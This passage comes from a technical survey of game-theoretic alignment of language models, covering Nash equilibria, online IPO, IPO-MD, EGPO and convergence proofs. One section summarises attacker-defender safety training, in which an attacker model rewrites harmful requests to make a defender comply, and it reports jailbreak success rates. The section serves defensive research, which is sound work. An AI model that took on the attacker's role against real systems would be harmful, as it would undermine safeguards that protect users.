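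The five raters from the previous section illustrate the difference. A won both of its head-to-head votes, but with a uniform dataset and β = 0.1, IPO gave B a probability of 0.65. The regularised equilibrium at the same β gives A 0.64, B 0.31 and C 0.05, because the opposing policy rarely answers C and B therefore gains little from beating it. At β = 1, the KL penalty keeps the equilibrium policy so close to uniform that C remains common, and B comes out slightly ahead of A, at 0.37 to 0.36.

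Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examined how much of this survives if the payoff is not the exact preference probability but some function Ψ of it. They consider the game without KL penalties and assume that no two responses tie. The equilibrium always selects a response that wins every head-to-head vote, when there is one, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

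The payoff only has to show which response the majority prefers, so the size of the majority can be badly wrong. A preference model with poor probability estimates can therefore still lead to the right winner.

A stronger property is Smith consistency, which means that a method gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set. This set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group. If three responses form a cycle and all beat a fourth, the Smith set consists of those three. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any Ψ that is continuous at ½, Smith consistency requires one more condition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½). Both the preference probability itself and the log-odds satisfy it. A preference model can break the condition if its output depends on the order of the two responses, and Shi and colleagues note that several models in use do not guarantee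 it.

The result for log-odds shows that the benefit comes from having an opponent who adapts. Both log-odds and plain probabilities reliably favour the winner of the head-to-head votes against such an opponent, but neither does against a fixed data policy.

### Objections

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences. In their example, three nearly equal groups of raters each care about one comparison, and the majorities form a cycle. If one group is slightly smaller, a reward-maximising policy puts all its probability on a single response, and if that group is slightly larger instead, the policy switches to another. The equilibrium stays close to one third for each response in both cases. However, the example omits the KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, a policy that maximises win rate against a uniform dataset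 also stays close to one third for each response, because the differences in win rate are tiny.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, without ties or penalties, the equilibrium has this kind of diversity exactly when no response wins every head-to-head vote. If one response does, the equilibrium is that response alone, even if there is a cycle elsewhere in the preferences. For example, if 51% of raters prefer A to B, the equilibrium gives A every time and ignores the other 49%. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium gives A a probability of about 0.52, but B keeps its share because of the penalty rather than the game.

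Some researchers favor preference matching, in which the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)) when Bradley-Terry holds. In the pair example, such a policy would give A with probability 0.8. Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three natural conditions makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. The conditions are that the payoff between two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, the payoff of a response against itself is constant, and neither depends on the number of responses.

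This impossibility applies to games without a KL penalty. With log-odds as the payoff, adding a KL penalty with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy gives an equilibrium proportional to exp(r(y)), as preference matching requires. But this is RLHF with an unusual reference policy, because the opponent drops out, as the data policy did for DPO. The game therefore offers no advantage to a developer who wants preference matching when Bradley-Terry holds, and otherwise the target has no agreed definition.

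Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, object to averaging win rates over opponents. Suppose one response wins 60% of comparisons against each of two equally common opponents, while another always beats the first opponent but wins only 20% against the second. Both average 60%, although the second response does badly against half its opponents. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, borrowed from finance, that gives more weight to bad outcomes. Both players still use the same policy at equilibrium, so self-play remains possible. In their experiments, win rates on preference did not fall significantly and win rates on safety improved. The main version of the method does not distinguish a response that everyone mildly likes from one that divides raters, since both can have the same p(y ≻ y'). To address this,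 they define another version with a risk measure over groups of raters.

The equilibrium can only be as good as the preference model. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, studied this limit without training the language model. Their method draws N responses from a base model, has a preference model compare every pair, and samples an answer from the equilibrium of the resulting game. They measure the quality of a policy by its duality gap, which is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against it minus the lowest win rate an opponent can hold it to. The gap is zero at the equilibrium of the game without penalties. With enough samples, the method's gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the typical error of the preference model and C measures how well the base model covers the possible responses. They also construct cases in which no algorithm can achieve a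 gap smaller than a constant multiple of εC.

They define C as the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the base model gives to any response. For free text, C is so large that the bound guarantees nothing about real prompts. Still, the method did much better than the base model on three preference datasets and matched a fine-tuned model on Reddit summaries.

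## Why IPO on fresh samples is self-play in the preference game

Offline IPO trains a best response to the policy that supplied the dataset. Calandriello and colleagues kept the IPO loss but drew both responses in every pair from the current policy. They proved that the average gradient step then points in the same direction as a step of self-play in the regularised preference game. On fresh samples, IPO therefore leads to the game's equilibrium.

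### The two updates

Write s(y) for log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so that the margin of y over y' is s(y) − s(y'). The online IPO loss is the average of

p(y ≻ y') (s(y) − s(y') − 1/(2β))² + p(y' ≻ y) (s(y') − s(y) − 1/(2β))²,

with y and y' drawn independently from SG[π], the current policy under a stop-gradient. In the experiments a preference model supplies the two probabilities, so each pair counts in both orders. Expanding the squares turns the loss into

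(s(y) − s(y') − (p(y ≻ y') − ½)/β)² + a term that does not depend on s.

The target margin therefore reflects the size of the majority. In the pair example, where 80% of raters prefer A to B, the target margin is 0.3/β.

In self-play, the policy climbs its own payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Let h(y) = ∇ log π(y), the direction in which the model's parameters must move to raise the log-probability of y fastest. The self-play direction is

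E[h(y) (p(y ≻ π) − β s(y))], with y drawn from π.

Proposition 4.2 of the paper states that the expected gradient of the online IPO loss is identical to the self-play update, which is true up to a constant factor. For the loss as written above, the gradient is −4/β times the self-play direction. The minus sign disappears in training because IPO minimizes the loss, while self-play maximizes the payoff.

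### The proof

Since the samples carry a stop-gradient, only the squared terms need differentiating. Both responses come from the same policy, so their names can be swapped without changing the average. Swapping them in the second half of the loss turns it into the first half, and the gradient becomes

4 E[p(y ≻ y') (s(y) − s(y') − 1/(2β)) (h(y) − h(y'))].

The rest of the proof uses two facts. First, preferences are antisymmetric, meaning p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y). Second, h averages to zero over responses from π, because the probabilities always sum to one and so their gradients sum to zero.

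Take the part with the target 1/(2β). Averaging over the other response in each product gives

−(1/(2β)) (E[p(y ≻ π) h(y)] − E[p(π ≻ y') h(y')]).

By antisymmetry, p(π ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ π). The 1 contributes the average of h, which is zero, and the remaining term is the other expectation with its sign reversed. This part therefore equals −(1/β) E[p(y ≻ π) h(y)].

The part with the log-ratios has four products. Two of them pair a response's log-ratio with its own h:

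p(y ≻ y') s(y) h(y) + p(y ≻ y') s(y') h(y').

After a swap of names in the second product, the weights are p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y). They sum to one, which leaves E[s(y) h(y)]. The cross terms pair the log-ratio of one response with the h of the other:

−p(y ≻ y') s(y) h(y') − p(y ≻ y') s(y') h(y).

The same swap makes the weights of the cross terms sum to one as well, so the preference drops out and leaves −E[s(y) h(y')]. Since y and y' are independent, this equals −E[s(y)] E[h(y')], which is zero because E[h(y')] = 0. Without antisymmetry, the preference would stay in the cross terms and the expectation would not factor.

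Adding the parts and restoring the factor of 4 gives

−(4/β) E[h(y) (p(y ≻ π) − β s(y))].

The pair example confirms the constant. Suppose the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of A, and it starts at the uniform reference with β = 1. The win rates against the policy are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, and h is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the self-play direction is 0.075. The squared loss has slope −0.6 on the half of sampled pairs that contain both responses, so its average gradient over all pairs is −0.3, which is −4 times 0.075.

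Nothing in the proof requires a separate parameter for every response. The result holds for any differentiable policy, including a neural network.

### What each condition does

If the responses come from a fixed data policy μ, the win rate is measured against μ, and h no longer averages to zero over the samples. Training then leads to the best response to μ, as in offline IPO.

The stop-gradient matters because a policy can also lower its average loss by changing which pairs it produces. Differentiating through the sampling would push the policy toward such changes even when they don't raise its payoff in the game.

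Antisymmetry can fail when a preference model's output depends on the order of the two responses. Let q(y, y') be its estimate with y shown first. If training uses q and 1 − q as the weights for the two orders, the IPO loss behaves as if the preference were

½ (q(y, y') + 1 − q(y', y)),

which is antisymmetric whatever q is. A self-play update that uses q directly does not make this correction. When the advantage of being shown first is the same for every pair, both updates ignore it, because a constant multiplies an average of zero. When the advantage varies between responses, they pull the policy in different directions.

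The equivalence also concerns only the average over all possible samples. A single batch can produce different updates under the two methods.

Calandriello and colleagues' Proposition 4.2 covers only Nash-MD-PG with a mixing weight of zero, although they describe the result as an equivalence between IPO and Nash-MD. That setting removes the mixture with the reference policy on which Nash-MD's convergence theorem depends.

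### A minimum that moves

Proposition 4.1 identifies the minimiser of the online IPO loss with the regularised equilibrium. Freeze the sampling distribution at the current policy π. The loss is then an offline IPO loss with μ = π, and its minimum is the best response to π. Training stops moving only if π is already that policy:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/β).

This is the equilibrium equation from the previous section, and it has exactly one solution. Unlike Proposition 4.2, the argument assumes that the policy can represent any distribution.

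"Minimiser" here means a fixed point, because each update changes the distribution that supplies the pairs and therefore changes the loss. The equilibrium minimises the loss defined by its own samples, but another policy can have a lower loss when that loss is computed on the other policy's samples.

The pair example with β = 0.1 shows the difference. When the margin of A over B is ρ, the average online loss is

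25 + 2 π(A) π(B) (ρ² − 6ρ).

During training, the logged loss starts at 25 under the uniform reference policy and falls to a minimum of about 22.9, when ρ is 1.28 and A has a probability of 0.78. It then rises to 24.2 at the equilibrium, where ρ is 3 and A has a probability of 0.95. The loss rises because a policy that nearly always answers A mostly produces pairs of identical responses, each of which has a loss of 25. A developer who stopped training at the minimum would stop too early.

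The fixed-point result also does not show that training reaches the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does under further conditions. The paper measures a policy's suboptimality by how far below one half an opponent can push its regularised payoff. If gradients are exact and β is large enough, this suboptimality shrinks by a constant factor at each step, down to a floor set by what the network can represent. The required β depends on how sharply the policy responds to its parameters and on how steep the objective remains away from its optimum.

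The best response to the policy changes whenever the policy does, so progress against the old opponent may be lost against the new one. With sampled gradients, the proof also requires batches that grow during training. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether the condition on β is necessary or only a product of their proof. In their synthetic games, online IPO's suboptimality sometimes rose during training.

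### Equal averages, unequal noise

Online IPO updates the policy through both responses in a pair, raising the log-probability of one relative to the other. Calandriello and colleagues call this a contrastive update. Nash-MD-PG updates the policy through only one response in the pair.

Tiapkin and colleagues show that self-play can use the contrastive form as well. Let b be 1 if y wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. The online IPO gradient on one labelled pair is

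(2/β) (h(y) − h(y')) (½ − b + β(s(y) − s(y'))).

This is a known estimator of the self-play gradient, apart from the factor 2/β and any clipping. It samples two responses and uses each as the baseline for the other. With this estimator, online IPO and self-play match on every sample as well as on average, provided the target margin is (b − ½)/β. One formula in the paper instead has b/(2β), with no second term for the reverse order. Implementing that formula literally would target the equilibrium at temperature 2β.

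The factor 4/β in the average gradient changes the step size in plain gradient descent. At β = 0.1, a step on the IPO loss is 40 times as large as a self-play step with the same learning rate. In their code, Calandriello and colleagues multiplied the loss by β, which leaves a factor of 4 whatever the value of β. Optimisers that rescale gradients to a standard size, such as the one in their experiments, remove most of the remaining difference.

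Averages can agree while one estimate is much noisier than the other. To compare the noise, Calandriello and colleagues define

f(y, y') = p(y ≻ y') − ½ − β s(y) + β s(y').

The one-sided estimate of the self-play direction is h(y) f(y, y'), and the contrastive one is ½ (h(y) − h(y')) f(y, y'). They prove that the contrastive estimate has no more variance than the one-sided one if

E[h(y) h(y') f(y, y')²] ≥ 0.

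The conclusion holds even without this condition. Since f changes sign when y and y' are swapped, the contrastive estimate is the average of the one-sided estimates for y and y'. These two estimates have the same variance, so averaging them cannot increase it. When the condition holds, the variance falls by at least half.

In the pair example the condition does not hold, because h has opposite signs for A and B. But when the policy gives A with probability 0.9, the contrastive estimate has 44% less variance. This comparison does not show whether online IPO is less noisy than Nash-MD-PG, which leaves the term β s(y') out of its updates. Contrastive updates also take more computation, since the gradient passes through both responses.

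### IPO-MD

Nash-MD improves on plain self-play by moving the opponent slightly towards the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues made the same change to online IPO and called the result IPO-MD. Both responses now come from the mixture

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − α) π_ref(y)^α,

again with a stop-gradient, and the loss is unchanged. At α = 0 this is online IPO. At α = 1 it is IPO on data from the reference policy. Mixing with the data policy μ instead would connect online IPO to ordinary offline IPO, but developers often have no access to μ.

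For a fixed m, IPO's solution is the best response to m, so a fixed point of IPO-MD satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ m)/β).

Nash-MD-PG has the same fixed point as IPO-MD for the same α and β, but it trains on responses from π and uses responses from m only as opponents. IPO-MD draws both responses from m, so its updates can raise or lower the probability of responses that π would rarely give.

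Proposition 5.1 compares the gradients. It gives the Nash-MD-PG gradient, written as the gradient of a loss, as

−E[h(y) (p(y ≻ m) − β s(y))], with y drawn from π,

and the IPO-MD gradient as 2/β times the same expression with y drawn from m. The factor is 2/β where the earlier calculation has 4/β because the proof counts each pair in only one order.

The formula for IPO-MD is wrong when α is above 0. The proof assumes that h averages to zero over responses from m, but m has a normalising constant that also depends on π. In the pair example with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the fixed-point policy gives A with probability 0.953 and the mixture gives it with probability 0.818. If the parameter is the log-odds of A, the average of h over m is the difference, −0.135. Keeping this term gives the correct gradient:

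−(4/β) × the covariance, over responses from m, of h(y) and p(y ≻ m) − β s(y).

At the fixed point, p(y ≻ m) − β s(y) is the same for every response, so the covariance is zero, as it should be. The published formula generally gives a nonzero gradient there.

The proposition's main point still holds after the correction: the two methods follow different gradients when α is above 0. With two responses and one parameter, the gradients differ only in size. In the example just given, IPO-MD's gradient is about 3.3 times as large near the fixed point, not counting the factor 4/β, because the mixture still produces B fairly often.

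With three responses, Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD steps can also differ in direction. In the cycle example, suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and a separate parameter for each response, a Nash-MD-PG step slightly raises the parameter for B, while an IPO-MD step slightly lowers it.

### The mixture as an equilibrium

Proposition 5.2 connects IPO-MD's fixed point to the original game. Raising the fixed-point equation to the power 1 − α and multiplying by π_ref(y)^α gives

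m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((1 − α) p(y ≻ m)/β).

The mixture is therefore the regularised equilibrium at temperature β/(1 − α). The trained policy π is a best response to that equilibrium at the lower temperature β, and is generally not an equilibrium itself. A developer who wants the equilibrium at temperature β could train at β(1 − α) and sample responses from the mixture, but this requires running both models.

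The five-rater example from the earlier sections, where A is the majority winner and B is the Borda winner, shows how much α matters. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.64 for A and 0.31 for B. IPO-MD's fixed point is almost the same at α = 0.125, with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.32. They change to 0.59 and 0.38 at α = 0.5, and to 0.33 and 0.65 at α = 1. A small α makes the training samples somewhat more stable without changing the result much, but a large α makes the result depend on the opponent again, as in offline IPO.

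These results assume exact samples from a mixture defined over whole responses. In practice, IPO-MD mixes the two models' logits one token at a time, as Nash-MD-PG does. The resulting distribution only approximates m because it is not proportional to π^(1 − α) π_ref^α, so Proposition 5.2 no longer applies exactly. Token-level mixture sampling is also slow. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language-model tests, estimating that each configuration would take around a thousand GPU-hours, and named this sampling as the main bottleneck.

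### The summarisation experiment of 2024

Calandriello and colleagues tested the online methods on summaries of news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters and started from a model fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. A preference model with three billion parameters labelled the new pairs, and PaLM 2 judged the results. The researchers tuned each method by its win rate against a fixed RL policy, then trained it with three random seeds and compared every seed of one method with every seed of another on 2,000 prompts.

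Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO, 60.8% with online SLiC, 62.1% with Nash-MD-PG and 79.1% with the RL baseline. It won 51.5% against IPO-MD, which was within the variation between seeds, so IPO-MD's mixture brought no visible benefit. The online versions of IPO and DPO did much better than the offline ones. The setup favoured the online versions because the starting model could already write good summaries for the preference model to choose between.

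The experiment did not directly test Proposition 4.2, because it had no self-play run at α = 0. The closest comparison was between IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, which both did best at α = 0.125. IPO-MD won 60.8% of the time, although the two methods have the same fixed point when α and β are the same. The best temperature β was 1 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, so in practice the two methods had different target policies.

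Online IPO also did best at β = 1. At that temperature, the exact equilibrium changes the starting model's odds between two responses by at most a factor of 2.72. For a policy within that limit to beat the RL baseline 79.1% of the time, the starting model would have to beat the baseline at least 58% of the time. This is unlikely, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the baseline by its performance against the starting model. The trained policy had probably moved much further from the starting model than the equilibrium allows. Calandriello and colleagues take the win rates as a sign that online IPO and IPO-MD came closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods did, but a policy that beats five particular opponents could still lose to another one.

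Later comparisons give mixed support for the ranking. In their work on EGPO, Zhou and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models on safety prompts. They implemented Nash-MD with a variant of the online IPO loss, and these models won about 70% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG. Against the reference policy, the two versions won 73% and 55% respectively. The variant draws its pairs from a nearly uniform distribution, so the gap reflects the choice of samples as well as the loss.

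Tiapkin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that online DPO did slightly better than online IPO, which won 47.2% of comparisons between the two, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Both beat the starting model about 93% of the time. The researchers' own method, Nash Prox, won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO. It uses an IPO-style loss with a second penalty that keeps the policy near a moving average of its own past weights. This makes each stage of training easier to stabilise without changing the equilibrium at which training should end.

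### IPO-MD in attacker-defender training

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, released in December 2025, applies IPO-MD to two models at once. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender answers the result. For harmful requests, a judge model rewards the defender for steering towards safe information and the attacker for getting it to comply. For harmless requests the rewards reverse, so the attacker tries to make the defender treat the request as dangerous.

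The game between attacker and defender is not constant-sum, because the attacker's reward is not the opposite of the defender's. If it were, the attacker could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. IPO-MD is used in two separate preference games, one in which the defender's answer competes with another answer to the same prompt, and one in which the attacker's prompt competes with another prompt for the same request. Each model trains on its own IPO-MD loss while the other keeps changing.

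The software that generated the responses could not mix two models token by token, so the researchers sampled from a moving average of each model's weights instead. This changes the theory, because the reference policy affects the average only as its starting point. If training settles, the average converges to the current model, and the fixed point is that of online IPO rather than IPO-MD. The published losses for the attacker and defender also multiply the log-ratio by β while keeping the target at 1/(2β). Taken literally, this raises the target margin at β = 0.1 from 5 to 50, although the paper's background section gives the loss in its usual form.

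The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. "DPO-MD" is the same training with the DPO loss, and "GRPO" uses the judge's numerical scores instead of its comparisons. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are collections of test prompts, and Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
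|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| DPO-MD | 4.7 | 8.5 | 94.4 | 61.3 |
| IPO-MD | 4.7 | 7.8 | 91.6 | 64.4 |

IPO-MD and DPO-MD performed about equally well, so the choice of loss mattered little here. The source of the responses mattered more. In the DPO version, sampling from the current models instead of the moving averages raised the attack success rate to 19.9% on HarmBench and 49.5% on WildJailbreak. IPO-MD's defender was weaker against attacks designed specifically for it. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for harmful prompts, still succeeded 30.0% of the time, down from 61.6% before training.

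## Which sampling scheme turns IPO into mirror descent

Online IPO follows the same gradient as self-play, but the strongest convergence results for the preference game are for mirror descent, which takes a different step. Mirror descent changes a response's log-probability by an amount that depends on its payoff, however rare the response is. A policy-gradient step changes the log-probabilities of rare responses much less, because the policy seldom produces them. Zhou and colleagues showed in their EGPO paper that the IPO loss can produce either step, depending on which responses it compares.

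### A loss with a separate opponent

Each response in online IPO has two roles. The gradient raises or lowers its probability, and it also serves as the opponent for the other response in its pair. Zhou and colleagues separate these roles. The compared pair (y, y') comes from a distribution ρ, and the loss uses win rates against an opponent μ:

L(ρ, μ) = E[(s(y) − s(y') − (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ))/β)²], with (y, y') drawn from ρ.

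As before, s(y) is log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). In earlier sections μ was the data policy, but here it can be any policy, including the current one under a stop-gradient. The target is the log-ratio margin of a best response to μ.

Raters' verdicts on single comparisons are enough, so the developer doesn't need to know the win rates. The developer draws a third response y'' from μ and asks a rater to compare each of y and y' with it. The target is 1/β if only y beats y'', −1/β if only y' does, and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues prove that this gives the right gradient on average.

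Ordinary IPO needs only two responses and one comparison because it draws the pair from the same distribution as the opponent. This doesn't work when the distributions differ. If a developer draws pairs uniformly and asks only which response is better, the uniform distribution also becomes the opponent, and training leads to a best response to random answers.

### The gradient and the matrix Σ

Suppose the policy has a separate logit θ(y) for each of K possible responses. Then s(y) − s(y') depends only on logits, and the loss is the average of (δ(y) − δ(y'))², where

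δ(y) = θ(y) − θ_ref(y) − p(y ≻ μ)/β.

This residual is the same for every response exactly when π is the best response to μ. Let P be the K × K table of preference probabilities, so that Pμ lists the win rates against μ. The gradient is

2Σ(θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β), with Σ = E[(e_y − e_y')(e_y − e_y')ᵀ].

Here Σ is a matrix rather than a summation sign, and e_y is a vector with a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. The effect of Σ is easier to see one response at a time. If w(y, z) is the probability that a pair consists of y and z, in either order, then

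(Σδ)(y) = the sum over all other responses z of w(y, z)(δ(y) − δ(z)).

Each comparison pulls the residuals of its two responses together. If comparisons link all the responses, directly or through a chain, the gradient is zero only when all the residuals are equal. The opponent therefore determines where training can converge, and the choice of pairs affects how it gets there and how quickly.

When y and y' are independent draws from one distribution ν, the gradient for response y simplifies to

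4ν(y)(δ(y) − E[δ]), with the average taken over ν.

### Uniform pairs and on-policy pairs

With uniform pairs, ν(y) is 1/K for every response, so the gradient treats common and rare responses alike. A step with learning rate ηβK/4 gives

θ(y) ← (1 − ηβ) θ(y) + ηβ θ_ref(y) + η p(y ≻ μ) + constant.

Normalising the policy's probabilities removes the constant. If the opponent is the current policy, the result is exactly the mirror-descent step for the regularised game. If the opponent is instead the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, the same loss gives Nash-MD.

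With pairs from the current policy, ν is π and

Σ = 2(diag π − ππᵀ),

where diag π is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The gradient becomes 4π(y)(δ(y) − E[δ]). If the opponent is also the current policy, this is −4/β times the self-play direction, in agreement with the previous section. Online IPO is therefore an ordinary policy gradient, and the extra factor π(y) separates it from mirror descent.

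The factor matters most when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. Suppose the policy in the cycle example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. C beats this policy 79% of the time, so C's probability should rise. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, the mirror-descent step raises it to 0.021, but an on-policy step with the same learning rate raises it to only 0.0105. A higher learning rate would raise it faster, but would also enlarge the steps for common responses, which could then overshoot.

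The table collects the methods covered so far, with m standing for the mixture of current and reference policies.

| Compared pair | Opponent | Resulting method | Where training can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset | Offline IPO | Best response to the dataset |
| Current policy | Current policy | Online IPO, or self-play by policy gradient | Regularised equilibrium |
| Current policy | m | Nash-MD-PG | Best response to m |
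| m | m | IPO-MD | Best response to m |
| Uniform | Current policy | Mirror descent | Regularised equilibrium |
| Uniform | m | Nash-MD | Best response to m |
| Uniform | Current policy, then a trial policy | EGPO | Regularised equilibrium |

Sources differ on who introduced the uniform-pair version. Horwitz and colleagues (May 2026) credit Calandriello and colleagues with both the loss with a separate opponent and the online IPO baseline they use. But Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, as in the second row of the table. Zhou and colleagues introduced the generalised loss, and they more accurately treat the uniform-pair and on-policy versions as separate baselines.

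### EGPO's look-ahead step

Mirror descent responds to the opponent's current policy, but in self-play the opponent moves at the same time. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) allows for this by first taking a mirror-descent step from π to a trial policy. It then returns to π and takes the step again, using win rates against the trial policy. Zhou and colleagues adapted EGPO from a 2021 algorithm for games with two different players, but here a single policy can play both sides because preferences are antisymmetric.

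Both steps use the IPO loss with uniform pairs and differ only in the opponent. A developer can therefore run EGPO as two gradient steps, without the inner training loop that many other methods use to approximate each mirror-descent update.

In the cycle example, the second step lets EGPO converge at step sizes where mirror descent diverges. With β = 0.01 and η = 1, a linear approximation near the uniform equilibrium shows mirror descent spiralling outwards. Its distance from the equilibrium, measured in log-probabilities, grows by 0.5% per step, while EGPO's shrinks by 2.5%. Mirror descent converges if η is below about 0.66, but even at its best step size the distance shrinks by only 0.17% per step. With no penalty (β = 0), mirror descent never converges, whereas EGPO still does for η below about 5.8.

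A large penalty removes this advantage. At β = 0.1 and η = 1, mirror descent shrinks the distance by 8% per step and EGPO by 12%. But EGPO computes two gradients per step, and two mirror-descent steps would shrink the distance by 16%.

### Convergence with the KL penalty

In their comparison of algorithms, Zhou and colleagues list mirror descent as converging to the regularised equilibrium only on average over its iterates, at a rate of about 1/T. Yet Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the final policy itself converges exponentially fast. They study magnetic mirror descent, in which a fixed "magnet" policy attracts the current one. With the reference policy as the magnet and step size h, the update is

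π(y) ← [π(y) π_ref(y)^(βh) exp(h p(y ≻ π))]^(1/(1 + βh)), followed by normalisation.

This step is identical to the uniform-pair IPO step when η = h/(1 + βh). After taking logarithms, the old logits have weight 1/(1 + βh) = 1 − ηβ, and the other two terms also match.

Sokota and colleagues require h ≤ β/L², where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. Subtracting ½ from every preference probability changes nothing in the game and makes L at most ½. In terms of η, their condition becomes

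η ≤ β/(¼ + β²),

and the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηβ at each step. The missing guarantee in Zhou and colleagues' table therefore exists, provided the step size is small enough. The familiar result about averages, which *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) also states, applies to constant-sum games in general, including games without a penalty, where the last policy can circle forever. Horwitz and colleagues also derive last-iterate guarantees for mirror descent when the penalty is strong enough.

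EGPO has the same factor of 1 − ηβ but allows larger steps. The published condition is η ≤ 1/(β + 2K + 1), which would be useless for text because K, the number of possible responses, is enormous. This dependence on K comes from a loose bound in the proof. The proof needs to limit how much a change in one policy can alter the win rates of another, and it allows for a change proportional to K. A win rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so its change depends on the largest preference probability instead. With that correction and exact win rates, the same proof works for

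η ≤ 1/(β + ½).

| Method | Guaranteed progress of the final policy | Largest step size at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | KL shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ | 0.04 |
| Nash-MD | Same factor, down to a floor of 2η/β | Depends on the floor required |
| EGPO | KL shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ | 1.96, with the corrected bound |

At β = 0.01 and the largest step size, the guaranteed reduction per step is 0.04% for mirror descent and about 2% for EGPO. Halving β makes guaranteed progress about four times slower for mirror descent but only about twice as slow for EGPO, so EGPO's advantage grows as the penalty weakens.

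On-policy IPO has no comparable guarantee. Tiapkin and colleagues' result from the previous section holds only when β is large enough. The factor π(y) makes progress very slow for rare responses, even when every win rate is exact.

EGPO's theorem also covers noisy win rates. The convergence rate stays the same, but the bound on the KL divergence levels off at 4σ² log(3K)/β, where σ² measures the noise and K is the number of responses. If each win rate comes from 100 independent comparisons, with ten responses and β = 0.1, this limit is about 0.34. Taking more steps or using a smaller step size does not lower it, so a tighter guarantee requires more comparisons per step or a stronger penalty.

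### Convergence without a penalty

The regularised equilibrium differs from the equilibrium of the original preference game. In the pair example at β = 0.1, an opponent who always answers A beats the regularised policy 51.4% of the time. *NashDreamer* (2026), which studies games with hidden information, similarly notes that when magnetic mirror descent uses a fixed magnet, an opponent can always exploit the final policy to some extent. It also reports that no convergence result is known for magnetic mirror descent when the penalty is weakened or the magnet is switched during training.

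One way to get close to the equilibrium without penalties is to use a very small fixed β. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO with a uniform reference policy can reach a duality gap of ε by setting β = ε/(4 log K). This gap, which Hosseini and colleagues also used, is zero at that equilibrium. The penalty accounts for at most half of the allowed gap. The number of steps grows roughly as 1/(ηε), so reaching a gap one-tenth the size takes about ten times as many steps.

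*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty. It analyses optimistic multiplicative weights, which forms a trial policy as EGPO does, but from the win rates already computed against the previous trial policy. Each update therefore needs one new set of win rates instead of two. The IPO loss with uniform pairs can implement this method too. The developer resets the reference policy to the current policy before every step, so the log-ratios in the gradient are zero and only the win rates remain.

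After an initial period, the final policy converges exponentially fast if η is below 1 and the game has an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Earlier work assumed that the equilibrium was unique, and its bounds grew exponentially as the probability of the equilibrium's rarest response fell. The new bounds grow only polynomially, although the bound on the initial period still contains that probability to the sixth power.

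The equilibrium must use every response, which is a demanding condition because each response must then win exactly half its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. This holds in the cycle example but fails in the pair example, where B should never appear. It also fails for ordinary text, since an incoherent answer loses to almost any sensible policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues mostly tested games constructed to meet the condition, with 10 or 100 responses. Optimistic multiplicative weights converged exponentially in the smaller games, and the regularised methods levelled off at a gap related to their β of 0.001. They did not have the resources to run tests on a language model.

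*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) needs no such condition. It converts an algorithm whose average policy converges into one whose final policy does. This works because payoffs are linear in the opponent's policy, so the payoff against an average of policies is the average of the payoffs. When the conversion is applied to optimistic multiplicative weights, the final policy's gap shrinks at a rate of log K/T in any two-player zero-sum game. The paper also cites a proof that ordinary optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly. This is compatible with the exponential rate of Chen, Zhou and colleagues, because the constants in that rate depend on the game and can be arbitrarily bad.

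For a language model, the conversion again requires averaging past policies, so a developer would have to keep the old networks or train a new one to imitate their average.

### Tests on small games

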